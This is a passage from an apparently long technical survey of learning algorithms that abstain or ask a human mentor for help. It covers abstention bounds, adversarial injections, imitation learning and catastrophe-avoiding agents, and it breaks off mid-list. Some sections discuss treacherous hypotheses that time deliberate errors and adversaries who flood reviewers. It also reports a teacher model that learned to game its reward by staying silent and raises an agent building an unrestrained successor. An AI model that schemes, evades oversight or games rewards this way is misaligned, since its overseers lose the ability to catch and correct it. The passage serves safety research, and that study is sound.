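Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, asked how much less often the learner must abstain if it may make k mistakes. Their algorithm abstains at most (k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1)) times.

Suppose the learner is allowed one mistake and starts with a million rules. On each case, it counts how many surviving rules predict each answer. If the smaller group has at least 1,000 rules, the learner abstains. The correct answer then eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. If the smaller group has fewer than 1,000 rules, the learner gives the majority's answer. If that answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules survive, and the learner can then answer only when all remaining rules agree, which adds at most 998 abstentions. The learner therefore abstains fewer than 2,000 times in total, and adjusting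 the threshold along the way lowers this bound to about 1,414.

The table gives the limits for a million rules, along with the worst loss that the allowed mistakes could cause in the running example:

| Mistakes allowed | Limit on abstentions | Worst loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 0 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 1,000,001 |
| 5 | 60 | 1,000,004 |
| 19 | 0 | 1,000,018 |

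Allowing one mistake cuts the abstentions by a factor of 500 but removes all protection at the critical decision, because an adversary can wait for a case on which a few hundred rules disagree with the majority and are right. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* extends the analysis with a 2016 version of the Littlestone dimension that takes the number of allowed mistakes as an input.

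A designer who can recognize possible critical decisions in advance can do better by marking them and having the learner wait for full agreement on those, while using the looser threshold on the rest. Extra abstentions only delete more rules, so this adds at most one abstention for each marked decision. As with cost weighting, this fails if nobody marks the decision that turns out to matter.

Sometimes the learner can also limit itself to the less harmful kind of mistake. Suppose the alarm should sound when *any* sensor in an unknown group shows red. Sayedi and colleagues give a fast algorithm that tracks which sensors it has confirmed as group members and which it has ruled out. It sounds the alarm if a confirmed sensor is red or if at least two undecided ones are, and stays silent only if it has ruled out every red sensor. If exactly one undecided sensor is red and no confirmed one is,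 it abstains. After each wrong alarm, it can rule out at least two more sensors, so with 40 sensors it makes at most 20 mistakes, and its mistakes and abstentions together never exceed 40.

All of those mistakes are false alarms. If the loss is 1,000,000 for a missed alarm and 1 for a false one, the total loss from mistakes is at most 20. The guarantee is strong at the worst moment, but it relies on the correct rule having this simple form.

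### A batch of arbitrary test cases

KWIK learning requires many abstentions because it assumes that every case may come from an adversary. Two lines of work assume that the learner also receives some ordinary cases, and aim to avoid abstentions on those. Their bounds use the *VC dimension* d of a class, which is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible combination. Cutoffs on a line have a VC dimension of 1, even when there are infinitely many of them and no mistake bound exists.

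In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) consider a learner that trains on n labeled cases from an ordinary distribution. An adversary who knows everything, including the trained rule, then replaces any number of the n cases in a test batch with its own. The learner sees the whole batch without labels before deciding which cases to answer.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for a second rule in the class that agrees with the trained one on all the training data but disagrees with it on many cases in the batch. It rejects the cases on which the two rules disagree and repeats the search on the rest, until no rule disagrees on more than a share ε of the batch. Because the correct rule is one of the candidates, the search would continue if the trained rule were wrong on more than that many of the remaining cases. Rejectron also never rejects a training case, so it rarely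 rejects fresh cases from the same distribution.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors in the batch and the share of ordinary cases that Rejectron would reject are both at most

> ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

With d = 10 and a million cases, ε is about 2%, which allows some 20,000 errors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do much better than √(d/n) in the worst case. They also show that a learner can reach a lower error rate by rejecting more, roughly d/(nε) of ordinary cases. Ruling out even one error in the batch would require ε below 1/n, which would put the limit on rejections above 100%.

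Rejectron's strength is catching an attacker who repeats a trick. In an experiment on handwritten letters, the researchers found images that a classifier got wrong and copied them many times into the test set. A method that decides what to reject without seeing the test set can't detect this cluster of copies. But there is no cluster to detect if the attacker strikes only once, at the critical decision.

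The guarantee requires that the correct rule is in the class and stays the same after training. If even the best rule errs on a share η of cases, the combined rate of errors and rejections can't in general fall below the order of √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%. The batch must also arrive before anyone needs the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a daily review of flagged images could still be useful when immediate decisions are necessary, though it comes too late for an irreversible decision.

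### Adversarial cases injected into a sequence

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a batch. Cases arrive one at a time from a fixed "clean" distribution, but an adversary may inject any number of its own. The labels are always correct, and the learner never finds out which cases are clean. Every mistake counts against the learner, but abstentions count only on clean cases.

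For cutoffs, waiting for agreement works very well. The learner abstains only when a reading falls in the gap between the highest known "no alarm" and the lowest known "alarm", so it makes no mistakes, whatever moment the adversary picks. The clean readings come in random order, and the nth one falls in the gap only if it is one of the two closest to the cutoff so far, one on each side. The probability of that is at most 2/n, so over a million decisions the learner abstains on at most about 28 clean readings on average. Injected readings can only narrow the gap.

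This result extends to classes with a finite *star number* s, where the learner makes at most about s · ln T clean abstentions over T decisions. The star number is the size of the largest set of cases where, for each case, some rule in the class differs from a fixed base rule on that case and no other in the set. It is infinite for most classes of interest. For example, if the alarm should sound inside one unknown range of readings, that range could be a tiny interval around any reading the learner hasn't seen, so the learner has to keep abstaining.

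A learner can avoid this by assuming that a reading between two "no alarm" readings is also "no alarm". It then makes at most one mistake for each range it hasn't discovered. But those mistakes are all missed alarms in ranges that ordinary data rarely reach, which is where critical cases are most likely.

For general classes, Goel and colleagues assume that the learner knows the clean distribution. Their algorithm measures the ambiguity of the surviving rules as the probability that they could label k random clean cases in every possible way. For each new case, it calculates how much ambiguity would remain after each possible answer. If both values are high, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more ambiguity, so a mistake always reduces the ambiguity by a constant factor. The algorithm makes on the order of d² ln T mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most 6d clean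 cases.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved this by adding up the ambiguity for all values of k, with the kth value multiplied by βᵏ. The sum starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, never falls below 1, and shrinks by at least a quarter with each mistake. Hence

> mistakes ≤ d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3), and expected clean abstentions ≤ 2T/β.

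With β = T = one million and d = 10, the bounds allow up to 480 mistakes and an average of two clean abstentions. One of those mistakes can still fall on the critical decision. Lowering the limit below one mistake would require β < 1/3, and the second bound would then allow the learner to abstain on everything.

The learner usually doesn't know the clean distribution exactly. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) prove that such a learner can be forced into many mistakes or abstentions on clean cases. Their adversary divides a million decisions (T) into about 1,000 blocks and secretly makes one of them clean. In each block, about one possible case in 1,000 has the answer "yes", and the learner can't tell which until it appears. Every answer therefore has about a 1/1,000 chance of being wrong, and every abstention has the same chance of falling in the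 clean block. Whatever the learner does, its mistakes and clean abstentions total on the order of √T, or 1,000.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extended this to a full trade-off and gave the first algorithm for all classes of finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown. Their lower bound implies that, for some class of VC dimension 1, no learner can keep both its average number of mistakes below 312 and its clean abstentions below 50 over a million decisions. A learner that knows the distribution can guarantee at most 48 mistakes on average and two clean abstentions.

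Blanchard and colleagues then closed the remaining gap. They showed that a learner can achieve about T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions for any α from 0 up to 1, and that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. At the balanced setting with d = 1, their bound allows about 6,900 mistakes in a million decisions. That error rate would be too high for a power grid, but it suits the application they describe, a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early, where a wrong guess wastes a little computing.

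The limit on clean abstentions assumes that the adversary fixes its injected cases in advance. For adversaries that react to the learner, Blanchard and colleagues have results only for more structured classes. For linear classifiers with p features and T decisions, the bound includes the term p⁵ ln⁵ T, which exceeds a million for two features and a million decisions, even before any constant factor. But their main algorithm's limit on mistakes holds against every adversary. If an attacker reacts to the learner, the failure should therefore appear as many abstentions, which an operator can see, rather than as extra mistakes.

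### When all the surviving rules are wrong

The learner is guaranteed to make zero mistakes only if the correct rule is in the class. Suppose every rule in the class checks only voltage, but a cyberattack can bring down the grid while the voltage looks normal. During such an attack, every rule predicts that nothing is wrong, so the learner gives that wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

A KWIK learner may never discover this, because it sees correct answers only when it abstains. If all its remaining rules agree on a wrong answer, it gives that answer and eliminates none of them. An operator can check a random share of the confident answers, and a single error proves that an assumption has failed. Li and colleagues left open how to adapt KWIK learning to cases where the correct rule is outside the class.

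The guarantee also doesn't cover a language model trained to say that it isn't sure. Such a model may have learned only which questions usually call for that reply.

### When abstaining is itself unsafe

An adversary who can't cause an error may still be able to choose when the learner abstains. The loss then depends on the fallback. If a person takes over the critical decision and is wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss is 50,000, a tenth of the expected loss from guessing between two equally likely rules. But if the grid will collapse in 30 seconds and the person needs five minutes, abstaining has the same effect as a missed alarm, and the loss is 1,000,000, twice the expected loss from guessing. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that hands control to the driver in unfamiliar weather, which is safe only if the driver is ready to take over.

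Yu and Blanchard mention conservative default policies as an alternative to human review. For a grid alarm, the default could be to sound the alarm whenever the rules disagree. This works however quickly a decision is needed, but as in the previous section, the false alarms could do almost as much harm as the disaster.

An adversary can also overwhelm the reviewers. In the setting with injected cases, abstentions on those cases don't count against the learner, so a guarantee of at most two abstentions on clean cases doesn't limit the total workload. If a team can review 100 cases a day and an adversary injects 10,000 in a morning, a critical case that arrives next could wait 100 days. Reviewing the highest-stakes cases first would help if the stakes are visible. Limiting how many cases each source can submit would also help, unless the adversary can pose as many sources.

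An operator can't tell from the log of abstentions whether an attack is under way, because the learner gets no information about which cases were clean. The operator can find out by running the learner on trusted cases it hasn't seen before. If it abstains on few of those but on many live cases, the live cases have changed. If it abstains on many of both, the learner is too cautious.

A learner can also abstain more often for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues cite commercial systems that classified gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. Declining to answer for those people would reduce the errors but deny them the service, so the researchers advise collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning for the task.

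UK AISI asks whether an oversight method such as debate could abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret. Abstaining removes the hard cases from training, so the overseer may never learn to judge them. The results on injected cases are encouraging because versions of these algorithms work even if the learner never sees the correct answer after it abstains. But these results are for yes-or-no questions where the correct rule belongs to a known class, and they don't penalize the learner for declining an adversary's question.

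Regret would normally include the value lost, c, each time the system declines a question. An adversary who can ask questions that make the system decline can therefore add c to the regret at will. To keep regret bounded, the designers would need either to limit how many such questions an adversary can ask or to measure regret against a reference policy that declines them too.

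## Asking for help when plausible models disagree

The learner that waits for full agreement deletes a rule after one wrong answer, which works only if the correct answer never varies. But a person's answers can vary. An engineer running a power grid may reduce demand in one emergency and wait in another that looks the same, so neither choice rules out a model that gives both some probability. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that weighs models instead of deleting them. It imitates a *mentor*, a trusted policy (usually a person) that it can ask what to do, and it asks when plausible models of the mentor disagree.

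Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the learner can start again after a failure, like a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. This learner's guarantees don't need that assumption, so they apply to a system that has only one chance.

### How the imitator decides when to ask

The imitator starts with a list of models of the mentor, which may be infinitely long. Each model gives a probability for every action in every situation, and each has a prior weight. The weights sum to 1, and w is the prior weight of the true model, the one that describes the mentor exactly. At each step the imitator does the following:

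1. It updates the weights. Whenever the mentor has acted, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Its own actions don't count as evidence.
2. It selects a *top set*. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, which is a small number.
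3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives, and takes the action itself with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it asks the mentor to choose.

Suppose the top set has two models. One gives an 80% chance that the engineer would reduce demand and a 20% chance that the engineer would wait, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator takes each action with the minimum of the two models' probabilities, so it reduces demand with probability 60%, waits with probability 20%, and asks for help with the remaining 20%. If one model is certain that the engineer would reduce demand and the other is certain that the engineer would wait, both minimums are zero and the imitator always asks.

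### An action the mentor would never take

The guarantees depend on the true model staying in the top set. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, it stays there at every step, however long the run.

The betting argument from earlier sections gives a short proof. Let v be the true model's current weight. When the mentor takes action a, the update multiplies v by μ(a)/ξ(a), where μ(a) is the true probability of a and ξ(a) is the weighted average of all the models' probabilities. It therefore multiplies 1/v by ξ(a)/μ(a). If the sums run over the actions the mentor might take, the average of that factor is

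> Σ μ(a) · ξ(a)/μ(a) = Σ ξ(a) ≤ 1.

So 1/v behaves like the capital of a gambler with no advantage. It starts at 1/w, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most (1/w)/(1/α) = α/w. The true model can leave the top set only if v falls below α, because the weights of any group of models add up to at most 1.

Now suppose there is something the engineer would never do, such as shutting down the whole grid. The true model gives that action a probability of zero. While the true model is in the top set, the minimum is zero too, so the imitator never takes the action by itself. If it asks, the engineer doesn't take the action either. Therefore

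> Pr[the imitator ever causes an event that the mentor would never cause] ≤ α/w.

This bound covers the whole run, and an adversary gains nothing by choosing the moment. If α is one millionth of w, the probability of such an error is at most one in a million, and in the running example the expected loss from such an error on the critical decision is at most 1. The designer doesn't have to know which decision is critical or write down what the mentor would never do.

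To cover events in the world rather than single actions, the result also needs a condition called *fairness*. The environment and the mentor must respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the mentor chose it. A fraudster who can tell when the machine is acting alone violates this condition. So does an engineer who becomes careless because the machine does most of the work.

### How often it asks

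An imitator that always asked would satisfy everything so far, so the guarantee is useful only with a limit on questions. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

> E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12)/α³.

The sum runs over infinitely many steps, so the probability of asking has to shrink, but the questions never have to stop. For example, a probability of 1/√t gives a finite sum of cubes and still produces about 2,000 questions in a million steps. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴ as w shrinks. Halving both w and α makes the bound 16 times as large.

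Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary travel agency. The mentor recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each time deciding whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature one-third of the time, two-thirds of the time or always, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible mentors. A client leaves for good when the recommendations clearly don't match those frequencies, so one who always wants a star leaves after the first restaurant without one.

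With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client left. About three steps in eight involved a client, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations. At step 1,000 of one run, models in the top set gave one possible recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used the lowest, 11%.

With 17 possible actions and equal prior weights, the proved bound for the same setup is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. A run of 32,768 steps would stay below that even if the imitator asked for help at every step, so the theorem gives no information about this run. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better proof could reduce the dependence on α.

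The experiment is encouraging about ordinary uncertainty, but it doesn't test treacherous hypotheses, which are right for years and then wrong once. Each wrong model in the experiment has the wrong frequency for some feature, so evidence against it builds up whenever the mentor makes a recommendation to that client.

### Events that are merely rare

Few people have exactly zero probability of making a disastrous mistake. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator itself chooses any action with at most the probability that the mentor would. It also asks the mentor for help with probability θ, and the mentor may then choose that action. The action's total probability is therefore at most (1 + θ) times the mentor's, which is at most double.

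That is still a strong result for an error on a single decision. Suppose the engineer has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of taking a disastrous action at each step, in any situation the imitator might reach. Over a million steps, the imitator's chance of a disaster is at most 0.2% (2 × 1,000,000 × 10⁻⁹) plus α/w.

But many harms build up over a series of individually harmless actions. The factors then multiply, and over 32,768 steps their product could reach 2³²⁷⁶⁸, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴. With this argument, we can bound the imitator's probability below 1% only if the mentor's is below about 10⁻⁹⁸⁶⁶.

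Cohen and colleagues prove another bound for rare events, based on the limit on questions rather than on the probability doubling at every step. With the settings of their experiment, it improves on the doubling argument only in runs of more than 10⁵⁰ steps. For 32,768 steps, it would require the mentor's probability to be below 10 to the power of −10²⁰. The theorem shows that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but the bound is far too weak to use as a safety margin.

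### Treacherous hypotheses that wait for different moments

Michael Cohen announced the work in 2021 in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The *inner alignment problem* is how to make sure that a trained model pursues the goal its designers trained it for. The post led to a long exchange about treacherous hypotheses, mostly with Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher.

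A treacherous hypothesis about the mentor may contain a reasoner with its own aims that deliberately chooses when to make an error. Hedge would reduce the hypothesis's weight only after the harm, but the imitator asks the mentor before acting, because the harmful prediction conflicts with the true model's. The hypothesis then loses weight because the mentor does something else. Each attempt leads to a question but no damage, so the dispute was mainly about the number of questions.

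Christiano described a case with N equally weighted hypotheses, of which one is correct, and N decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which are right. Every decision therefore looks the same to the imitator, with one hypothesis disagreeing with all the others, so it has to ask for help every time.

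The number of questions is then about 1/w, the same as the number required for zero mistakes in the previous section. An ordinary Bayesian predictor tolerates some errors, and its error bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The difference is enormous if the mentor is a person, because Christiano thought w would probably be less than 2^(−10¹⁴).

Cohen accepted the example but found it far-fetched. He expected that if the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that outweigh the truth would predict something else. As long as each observation removes a fixed share of the rivals, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/w. That stage could end once the only rivals left are those that can predict the mentor and err on purpose. The important quantity is then the weight of these treacherous hypotheses relative to the true one.

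### Kosoy's query bound

Kosoy turned that comparison into a bound. Her sketch assumes two actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that make definite predictions. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, so the system discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. All treacherous hypotheses together have a weight of at most ε. Let p₀ and p₁ be the combined prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict 0 and 1, respectively.

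- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, the system answers 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, it answers 1.
- Otherwise it asks, and deletes the hypotheses that were wrong.

A lead of more than ε can't come from treacherous hypotheses alone, so they can't decide the answer. When the system asks, the two sides are within ε of each other, and the mentor's choice removes nearly half the weight. About log₂(1/ε) questions bring the total weight down to around ε. No more than about ε/δ hypotheses can then remain, and each further question removes at least one. The number of questions is therefore on the order of

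> log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With a million hypotheses of equal weight, δ is 10⁻⁶. If at most 0.1% of the weight is treacherous, 15 questions leave at most 1,030 hypotheses, so the total number of questions is below 1,050. Waiting for full agreement could take 999,999 questions. In Christiano's example, nearly all the weight is treacherous, so ε is close to 1 and the reduction in questions disappears.

Asking for help less often makes the system less safe. Kosoy assumes that a predictor without treacherous hypotheses is safe, but honest hypotheses can also be wrong. If most of them predict that the engineer would wait during an unfamiliar emergency, and the true one doesn't, the system waits without asking. Her rule therefore protects against errors when a hypothesis determines their timing, but not when the environment does. Kosoy also points out that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each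 comes from a harmless hypothesis.

Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the number of questions for mentors who always act predictably. For mentors who act partly at random, he expected the number to grow with (ε/δ)², and he gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. A model of the mentor might take a trillion bits to write down, and it wouldn't surprise him if the shortest honest model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one, a difference of one part in ten billion. If each extra bit halves a model's prior weight, those 100 bits make the ratio 2¹⁰⁰. Asking 2¹⁰⁰ questions at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years.

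Cohen expected a treacherous model to be longer than one that only predicts the mentor, because it has to work out both what the mentor would do and when to deviate. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Similarly, a simple reasoner might work out facts about people that a direct model would have to include explicitly. Neither argument establishes the size of the ratio, and nobody has measured it.

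Kosoy proposed changing the prior to remove one advantage of simulation hypotheses, which is that they can use fewer bits to describe where in the world the learner's data come from. Her prior would not count those bits against any hypothesis, up to a large limit. Christiano found the approach frightening because an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior.

### Whether they would spread out

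A large ratio leads to many questions only if the hypotheses err at different moments, since one question removes all those that err together. Cohen argued in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that hypotheses gain nothing by spreading out their errors. Some moments are much better than others for doing damage, and many hypotheses should therefore err at the same ones. Spreading out the errors would use up the mentor's time and help the hypotheses that err later, but a hypothesis that errs early loses its weight and doesn't benefit.

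Evan Hubinger objected that the list also contains hypotheses that cooperate. They could all predict correctly until the true model dropped out of the top set, then all err together. Cohen answered that the true model doesn't drop out if α is low enough, as the 1 − α/w theorem establishes.

Christiano's counterargument supposes that the mentor has time to answer only a billion questions and that there are a billion competent treacherous hypotheses. If the operator's loss were smaller than the harm from the billionth-best opportunity to cause harm, then one of the billion best opportunities would have gone unguarded, and a competent reasoner would have used it. The loss must therefore be at least that large. If the system asks at random, a similar argument with two billion hypotheses gives an expected loss of at least half the harm from the two-billionth-best opportunity. He said the argument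 wasn't fully formal.

Cohen replied that this gets the order of events wrong. The imitator asks a question when hypotheses in its top set disagree, rather than scheduling questions in advance, so an attempt at harm brings in the mentor. An attempt could succeed only if the operators later raised α to save the mentor's time, but by then any hypothesis that had already erred would be gone.

Cohen is right about safety for the algorithm as he defines it. The bound α/w doesn't depend on the number of treacherous hypotheses, provided the mentor answers every question. But real mentors have limited time, and when it runs out, the operators must either stop the system or let it act without the guarantee. The theorem doesn't rule out this happening early. Cohen's argument about incentives is plausible for reasoners that compete with one another, but he acknowledged that it might be hard to formalize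 as more than an extra assumption.

A hypothesis can also err at its own particular moment without having an incentive to. Suppose the list contains every program, and each extra bit of length halves the prior weight. If adding an instruction such as "at step 731,204, shut down the grid" to the true model takes 39 bits, about 20 of them for the number, the altered copy has about 2 × 10⁻¹² of the true model's weight. This ratio stays the same until step 731,204, because the two make the same predictions until then. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, as in the experiment, the copy is in the top set whenever the true model has at least 1% of the total weight. The same applies to a copy for each of the first million steps, so the imitator would ask for help at every one of them.

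Raising α to 10⁻¹⁰ would exclude those copies, but it is safe only if the true model's weight is far above 10⁻¹⁰. This supports Christiano's view that the number of questions is the main obstacle, without assuming scheming reasoners.

### Choosing α and checking the list

Setting α requires a guess at w. Cohen and colleagues advise a value a few orders of magnitude below w, but offer no general way to estimate w. If α is far too low, the operators will notice because the system asks the mentor too many questions. If α is above w, the guarantee becomes empty, and the only symptom may be that the system asks few questions, which operators could mistake for a good sign.

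One way to raise w is to let the mentor make the first N decisions and use the resulting weights as the new prior. If half the weight is on models that assign high probability to the wrong action, one decision nearly doubles the true model's weight. If each rival model deviates from the true one at a different step, that weight hardly changes.

The true model also has to be on the list, which is the realizability assumption again. Cohen pointed out that the imitator can be larger than the mentor it models, so the list could in principle include an exact model of the mentor. The paper still concedes that the assumption is infeasible in many settings, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. It suggests, but doesn't prove, that a close approximation might be enough if the approximation also gives disasters a low probability.

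If no model on the list is accurate, the models may all agree on a wrong action. The mentor can expose this by checking a random sample of the unassisted steps, but a list whose models are accurate everywhere except at the critical decision would pass this check.

No computer can update weights on every possible program. One could instead train many neural networks and ask for help when they disagree, but networks with the same architecture and training data may share the same errors. When a commenter raised this, Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning. Hubinger added that gradient descent searches locally and tends to find whichever model is easiest to reach, so it may never find the true one.

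Kosoy suggested training a network on a wide range of artificial environments, with a reward for declining to predict when it is unsure. If the network almost never erred in those environments, and the real world resembled them, it should rarely err in use. Hubinger doubted that a system could be competitive and still be unable to tell the artificial environments from the real world.

### Later versions of the idea

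Developers often train a language model to earn a reward while penalizing it for moving too far from a *base policy*, usually a model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an ordinary Bayesian imitator is a poor base policy. In a new situation, the imitator can't rule out simple behaviors that a person would never show, so the penalty to the trained model for adopting one is small.

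In their experiment, a language model played a teacher whose reward depended on how positive a student's replies were. The model learned that silence worked fairly well, because an empty reply counted as neutral. One version often stayed silent even under a fairly tight limit on its distance from the base policy. That limit permits constant silence only if the base policy gives it a probability of at least about one in 22,000. The researchers doubted that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the base policy probably made silence more likely than it is among people.

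They propose using the minimum over the top set as the base policy. While the true model is in the top set, this policy's probabilities are never higher than the mentor's, so the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the mentor. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. Where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse a set of neural networks as a substitute without a strong argument that it covers all the plausible models.

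The same caution can apply to the consequences of an action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where one of several plausible theories is correct, but we don't know which. Following the majority of the theories can miss a danger that only the correct one predicts, but the highest estimate of harm among them is never below the correct theory's estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends this to ambiguous instructions, so that a system could reject an action that is dangerous under only some plausible readings of a safety rule.

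Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, reduce the dependence on w. Their agent pursues rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward as low as −L. After a long period of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the value the agent expects falls to −1 or below. The expected number of these safety handovers is at most

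> (L/(1 − γ)) · ln(1/w),

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, and w is now the prior weight of the true environment. Halving w adds a fixed amount to this bound, whereas it multiplies the imitator's bound by 16.

But to guarantee that the agent never causes a given kind of event before a mentor does, L must be at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and C is a constant. For a disaster that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit on handovers is again above 2¹⁰⁰. The limit now grows exponentially with the complexity of the disaster, which may be an improvement, since many disasters are easier to describe than a person.

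The agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and it avoids beneficial novelties along with harmful ones. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent might also build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

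## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations to limit the cost of each error

The imitator in the previous section asks for help when plausible models of its mentor disagree, so how many questions it asks depends on the weight it initially gives the true model. An agent can instead ask when its situation is unlike any in which the mentor has shown it what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) prove a guarantee for such an agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The guarantee needs no prior weights, but it assumes that danger can't change much between similar situations.

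### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

At each step t, the agent sees an input xₜ and either takes an action yₜ or asks the mentor, in which case it takes the mentor's action. Let μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) be the probability that the action avoids catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T steps is then the product

> μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

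The risks at different steps don't have to be independent, because each factor already assumes survival up to that point.

A single fatal error makes this product 0 but barely changes the average of its factors. If the factor for the critical decision is 0 and the other 999,999 factors are 1, the average is still 99.9999%.

Regret in this setting is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. With a regret of 0.01, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 99% of the mentor's. With a regret of 1, it is about 37%. If the agent ever takes an action certain to cause catastrophe, its regret is infinite. This measure is stricter than the plain difference between the products. Over a long enough run, even a careful mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe may approach zero, and the plain difference would then approach zero for a reckless agent too.

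Sublinear regret is not enough, because catastrophe can become almost certain even as the average regret per step goes to zero. If regret grows as √T, it reaches 1,000 after a million steps. That averages only 0.001 per step, but it makes the agent's chance of survival e^(−1000) times the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for subconstant regret, where the total goes to zero as the run gets longer.

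The agent never observes μ, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers and is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. The paper suggests that if no available mentor is almost always safe, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether."

The comparison also uses the inputs the agent actually encounters, so it doesn't penalize an agent for steering into situations that are dangerous even for the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to actions with lasting effects, which the next section covers.

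### Borrowing an answer from a similar situation

Suppose that n numbers describe each input, so that any two inputs have a distance between them. Let πᵐ(x) be the mentor's action on input x. *Local generalization* is the assumption that, for some fixed number L and all inputs x and x′,

> |μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The left-hand side compares the mentor's action for x with the action the mentor would take on x′, when both are applied to x. If x and x′ are close, using the action for x′ instead can change the risk only slightly.

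For example, an engineer might reduce demand whenever the load on a grid is above 90% of capacity and wait otherwise. At a load of 90.1%, an agent that copies what the engineer did at 89.9% waits when it should reduce demand. If L is 1 and load is measured as a fraction of capacity, this error adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk. The mentor can still switch abruptly between actions, but only where both are almost equally safe.

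### Why similarity alone is not enough

Even with this assumption, an agent can face a problem that requires it to keep asking for help forever. Plaut and colleagues prove this with inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1 and two possible actions. They divide this interval into equal sections and flip a coin for each one to decide which action is perfectly safe there. The other action is also safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises toward the middle. Because both actions are safe at every edge, the coin flips can be independent without violating local generalization, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another.

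With L = 1 and 20,000 sections, the wrong action has a risk of at most 1 in 40,000, and 1 in 80,000 on average. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 10,000 questions leaves at least 10,000 sections without an answer. About 500,000 inputs fall in those sections, and the agent guesses wrong on about 250,000 of them. Its regret is about 250,000/80,000, or 3.1, so it has a 4% chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

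If Q is the expected number of questions, the worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to L√(T/(Q + 1)). In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking goes to zero is therefore almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The catastrophe in this construction comes from hundreds of thousands of small risks, not from any single critical decision.

Plaut and colleagues avoid this result by adding the usual conditions for online learning. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the adversary is smoothed. The construction violates both conditions because it needs policies with more and more independent choices as T grows.

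### How the agent decides when to ask

The algorithm combines Hedge, which gives less weight to policies that have made more errors, with a check on how familiar the situation is. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small probability p, it asks the mentor, however familiar the situation is. Only these random questions update Hedge's weights.
2. Hedge selects a policy, usually at random according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action.
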